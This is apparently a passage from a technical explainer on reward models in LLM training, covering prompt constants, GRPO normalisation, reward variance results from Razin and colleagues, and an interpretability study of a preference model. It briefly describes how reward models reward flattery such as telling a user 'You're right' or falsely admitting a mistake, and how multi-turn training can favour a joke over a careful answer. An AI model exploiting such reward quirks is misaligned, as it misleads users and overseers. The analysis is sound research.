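| Averaging reward models | No effect on choices within a prompt | Doubles a model's weight if only that model changes | Changes the trade-offs |
| Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty | No effect | Same as halving $\beta$ | Changes the policy |
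| Group-normalised policy gradients | No effect | No effect | Changes the updates |
| Multi-turn reinforcement learning | Can change the policy | Same as halving $\beta$ | Changes the policy |

**Filtering by threshold.** If a developer keeps every response that a pairwise model scores above 2, the filter may keep all the responses to one prompt and none to another only because the prompt constants differ. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* recommends a calibration step that turns scores into probabilities before a system uses them for safety checks or to route questions. If the constants vary, one calibration curve for all prompts is not enough, because two responses with the same score can have very different chances of approval. The developer also needs a reference answer for each prompt or labels on single responses.

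**Averaging several models.** When a developer averages two reward models, the one with the wider spread of scores has more influence, and its spread may be wider only because its annotators were more consistent. Adding log-odds also lets a strength in one respect offset a weakness in another. In an example from Wang and colleagues, one response beats the reference 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, while another beats it 45% of the time on helpfulness and 99% on harmlessness. Their log-odds add up to the same total. Adding the transformed scores instead raises the likelihood of the first response relative to the second by a factor of 1.8. If the two judgments are independent, this is the ratio of the responses' chances of being good in both respects.

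**Group-normalised gradients.** GRPO in its usual form subtracts the group's average score from each score, then divides by the group's standard deviation. Scores of 0, 0, 0 and 1 become −0.6, −0.6, −0.6 and 1.7, and so do scores of 0, 0, 0 and 0.01. A negligible difference, or noise in the reward model, can therefore change the policy as much as a large difference. If there is also a KL penalty, dividing by the standard deviation makes the penalty relatively weaker on prompts where the scores are close together.

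A pairwise reward model can add an arbitrary constant to every score for a given prompt. These constants cancel in training when the policy cannot influence which prompts it gets, but in a multi-turn conversation its first reply affects what the user writes next. Suppose a careful answer to a tax question usually leads to a hard follow-up, where typical replies score −2, while a joke leads to small talk, where they score 2. If training adds up the scores over the conversation, the joke gains 4 points over the careful answer on the second turn, and that difference can come entirely from the constants. Subtracting the average score for each prompt removes the difference, but it also removes any credit for steering the conversation somewhere useful.

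### Does only the ranking matter?

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model that ranks responses perfectly is optimal for best-of-N selection. Its other results show that ranking responses correctly is not enough for reinforcement learning.

Razin and colleagues study reward variance, which is how much the scores vary among the responses the current policy is likely to write. If it is low, the policy gets almost no signal about which way to change. They prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the variance to the power of −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises the lower bound on that time tenfold. A reward model can rank every pair correctly and still train the policy arbitrarily slowly if it gives nearly equal scores to all likely responses.

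In their experiments, an existing reward model served as the true reward. They trained other reward models on its preferences, using different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from a public dataset. They also made a perfectly accurate reward that gave a weak training signal by shrinking the gaps between the true reward's scores without changing their order. They put all the rewards on a common scale.

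| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's own responses |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's own responses | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Trained on an even mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% |
| Trained on the public dataset | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| The true reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| The true reward with smaller gaps | 0.111 | 100% |

The last reward in the table improved a 2.8-billion-parameter policy much more slowly than less accurate ones did. In the first couple of passes through the prompts, a learned reward model worked better than the true reward. Across the rewards tested, variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the rise in true reward after one pass, while accuracy on the policy's own responses had a correlation of −0.28. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. The exact correlations mean little because there were only a handful of reward models, one of them built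 to be accurate and weak, but the accurate reward clearly did worse than less accurate ones.

Larger gaps than those in the true reward made training faster, so these results do not show that the true reward's gaps are the best ones for training. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the learned models and sometimes fell. In a second experiment with public reward models, the model whose scores had the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score but not in the true reward, because it was inaccurate.

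The best reward model for training also varied with the policy. A reward model that separates one policy's typical responses well may give another policy's responses almost identical scores, and a single accuracy figure on a public benchmark cannot capture this difference.

A developer needs to know what the reward model estimates even when only the ranking matters, because selective ratings, the choice of negatives and the comparison distribution can each change which response ranks first.

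### Too few responses per prompt

The other objection is that estimands describe what a model would learn from unlimited data, while a real dataset often has two responses per prompt and one label for the pair. No network can learn an individual response's approval rate or win rate from so little data.

A reward model that fits its preference labels exactly can exaggerate how strongly annotators prefer one response to another. Azar and colleagues point out that if annotators prefer a response 80% of the time, a few labels can easily all agree. Three labels will all favour that response 51% of the time, and a perfect fit would then need an infinite gap between the two responses' rewards. In practice, reward models do not fit the labels this closely, partly because developers regularise them. Azar and colleagues argue that this underfitting keeps the final policy near the reference policy,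 and that direct preference optimisation loses this protection by skipping the reward model.

A network learns from features that many responses share, rather than learning each response separately. *Interpreting Preference Models* examines these features in a reward model trained on part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. It uses sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal state into features that people can often interpret, and removes features one at a time to see how the score changes. Many of the features that most affect the score look superficial. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer raised its score, as did telling the user "You're right" and admitting a mistake when the original answer had been correct. Web addresses lowered the score so much that a response with a made-up link scored lower than an irrelevant fact about Paris.

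At first sight this supports the objection, because the network seems to have learned crude shortcuts in place of any statistical target. But a reader of the post counted how often "https://" appeared in the training data. It was only in the preferred response in 199 pairs and only in the rejected one in 940. If a scorer could see nothing but whether a response contains a link, the pairwise loss would give links a score of

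$$\log\frac{199}{940}=-1.55.$$

The estimand predicts this penalty for a scorer that relies on this feature. The same count for "I don't know" was 165 to 230, which gives a smaller penalty of −0.33. The real network has access to much more than one feature, so these figures predict the direction of its tendencies better than their size.

The study examined only the 2,000 pairs with the largest score gaps, used short test prompts, and could not fully explain the effects of links or repeated text. The same reader suggested that the strange test answers might show only how the model behaves on unusual text, and that its judgments of ordinary responses could be subtler. The model was also small and did not separate preferred from rejected responses very well. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds this kind of analysis into the reward model, so a developer can trace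 each score to a few features.

Other experiments also show that the estimand affects rewards learned from limited data. In the "Describe Paris" study by Procaccia and colleagues, each description appeared in only one comparison, yet adding near-duplicates changed the average rewards as the theory predicted.

Collecting more comparisons in the same way would make the estimate of the average penalty for links more precise. It would not by itself remove the penalty, even though annotators preferred the response with the link in 17% of the pairs where only one response had one. To score those responses correctly, the network would have to learn what makes a link useful, which would require enough examples of useful links in the training data.
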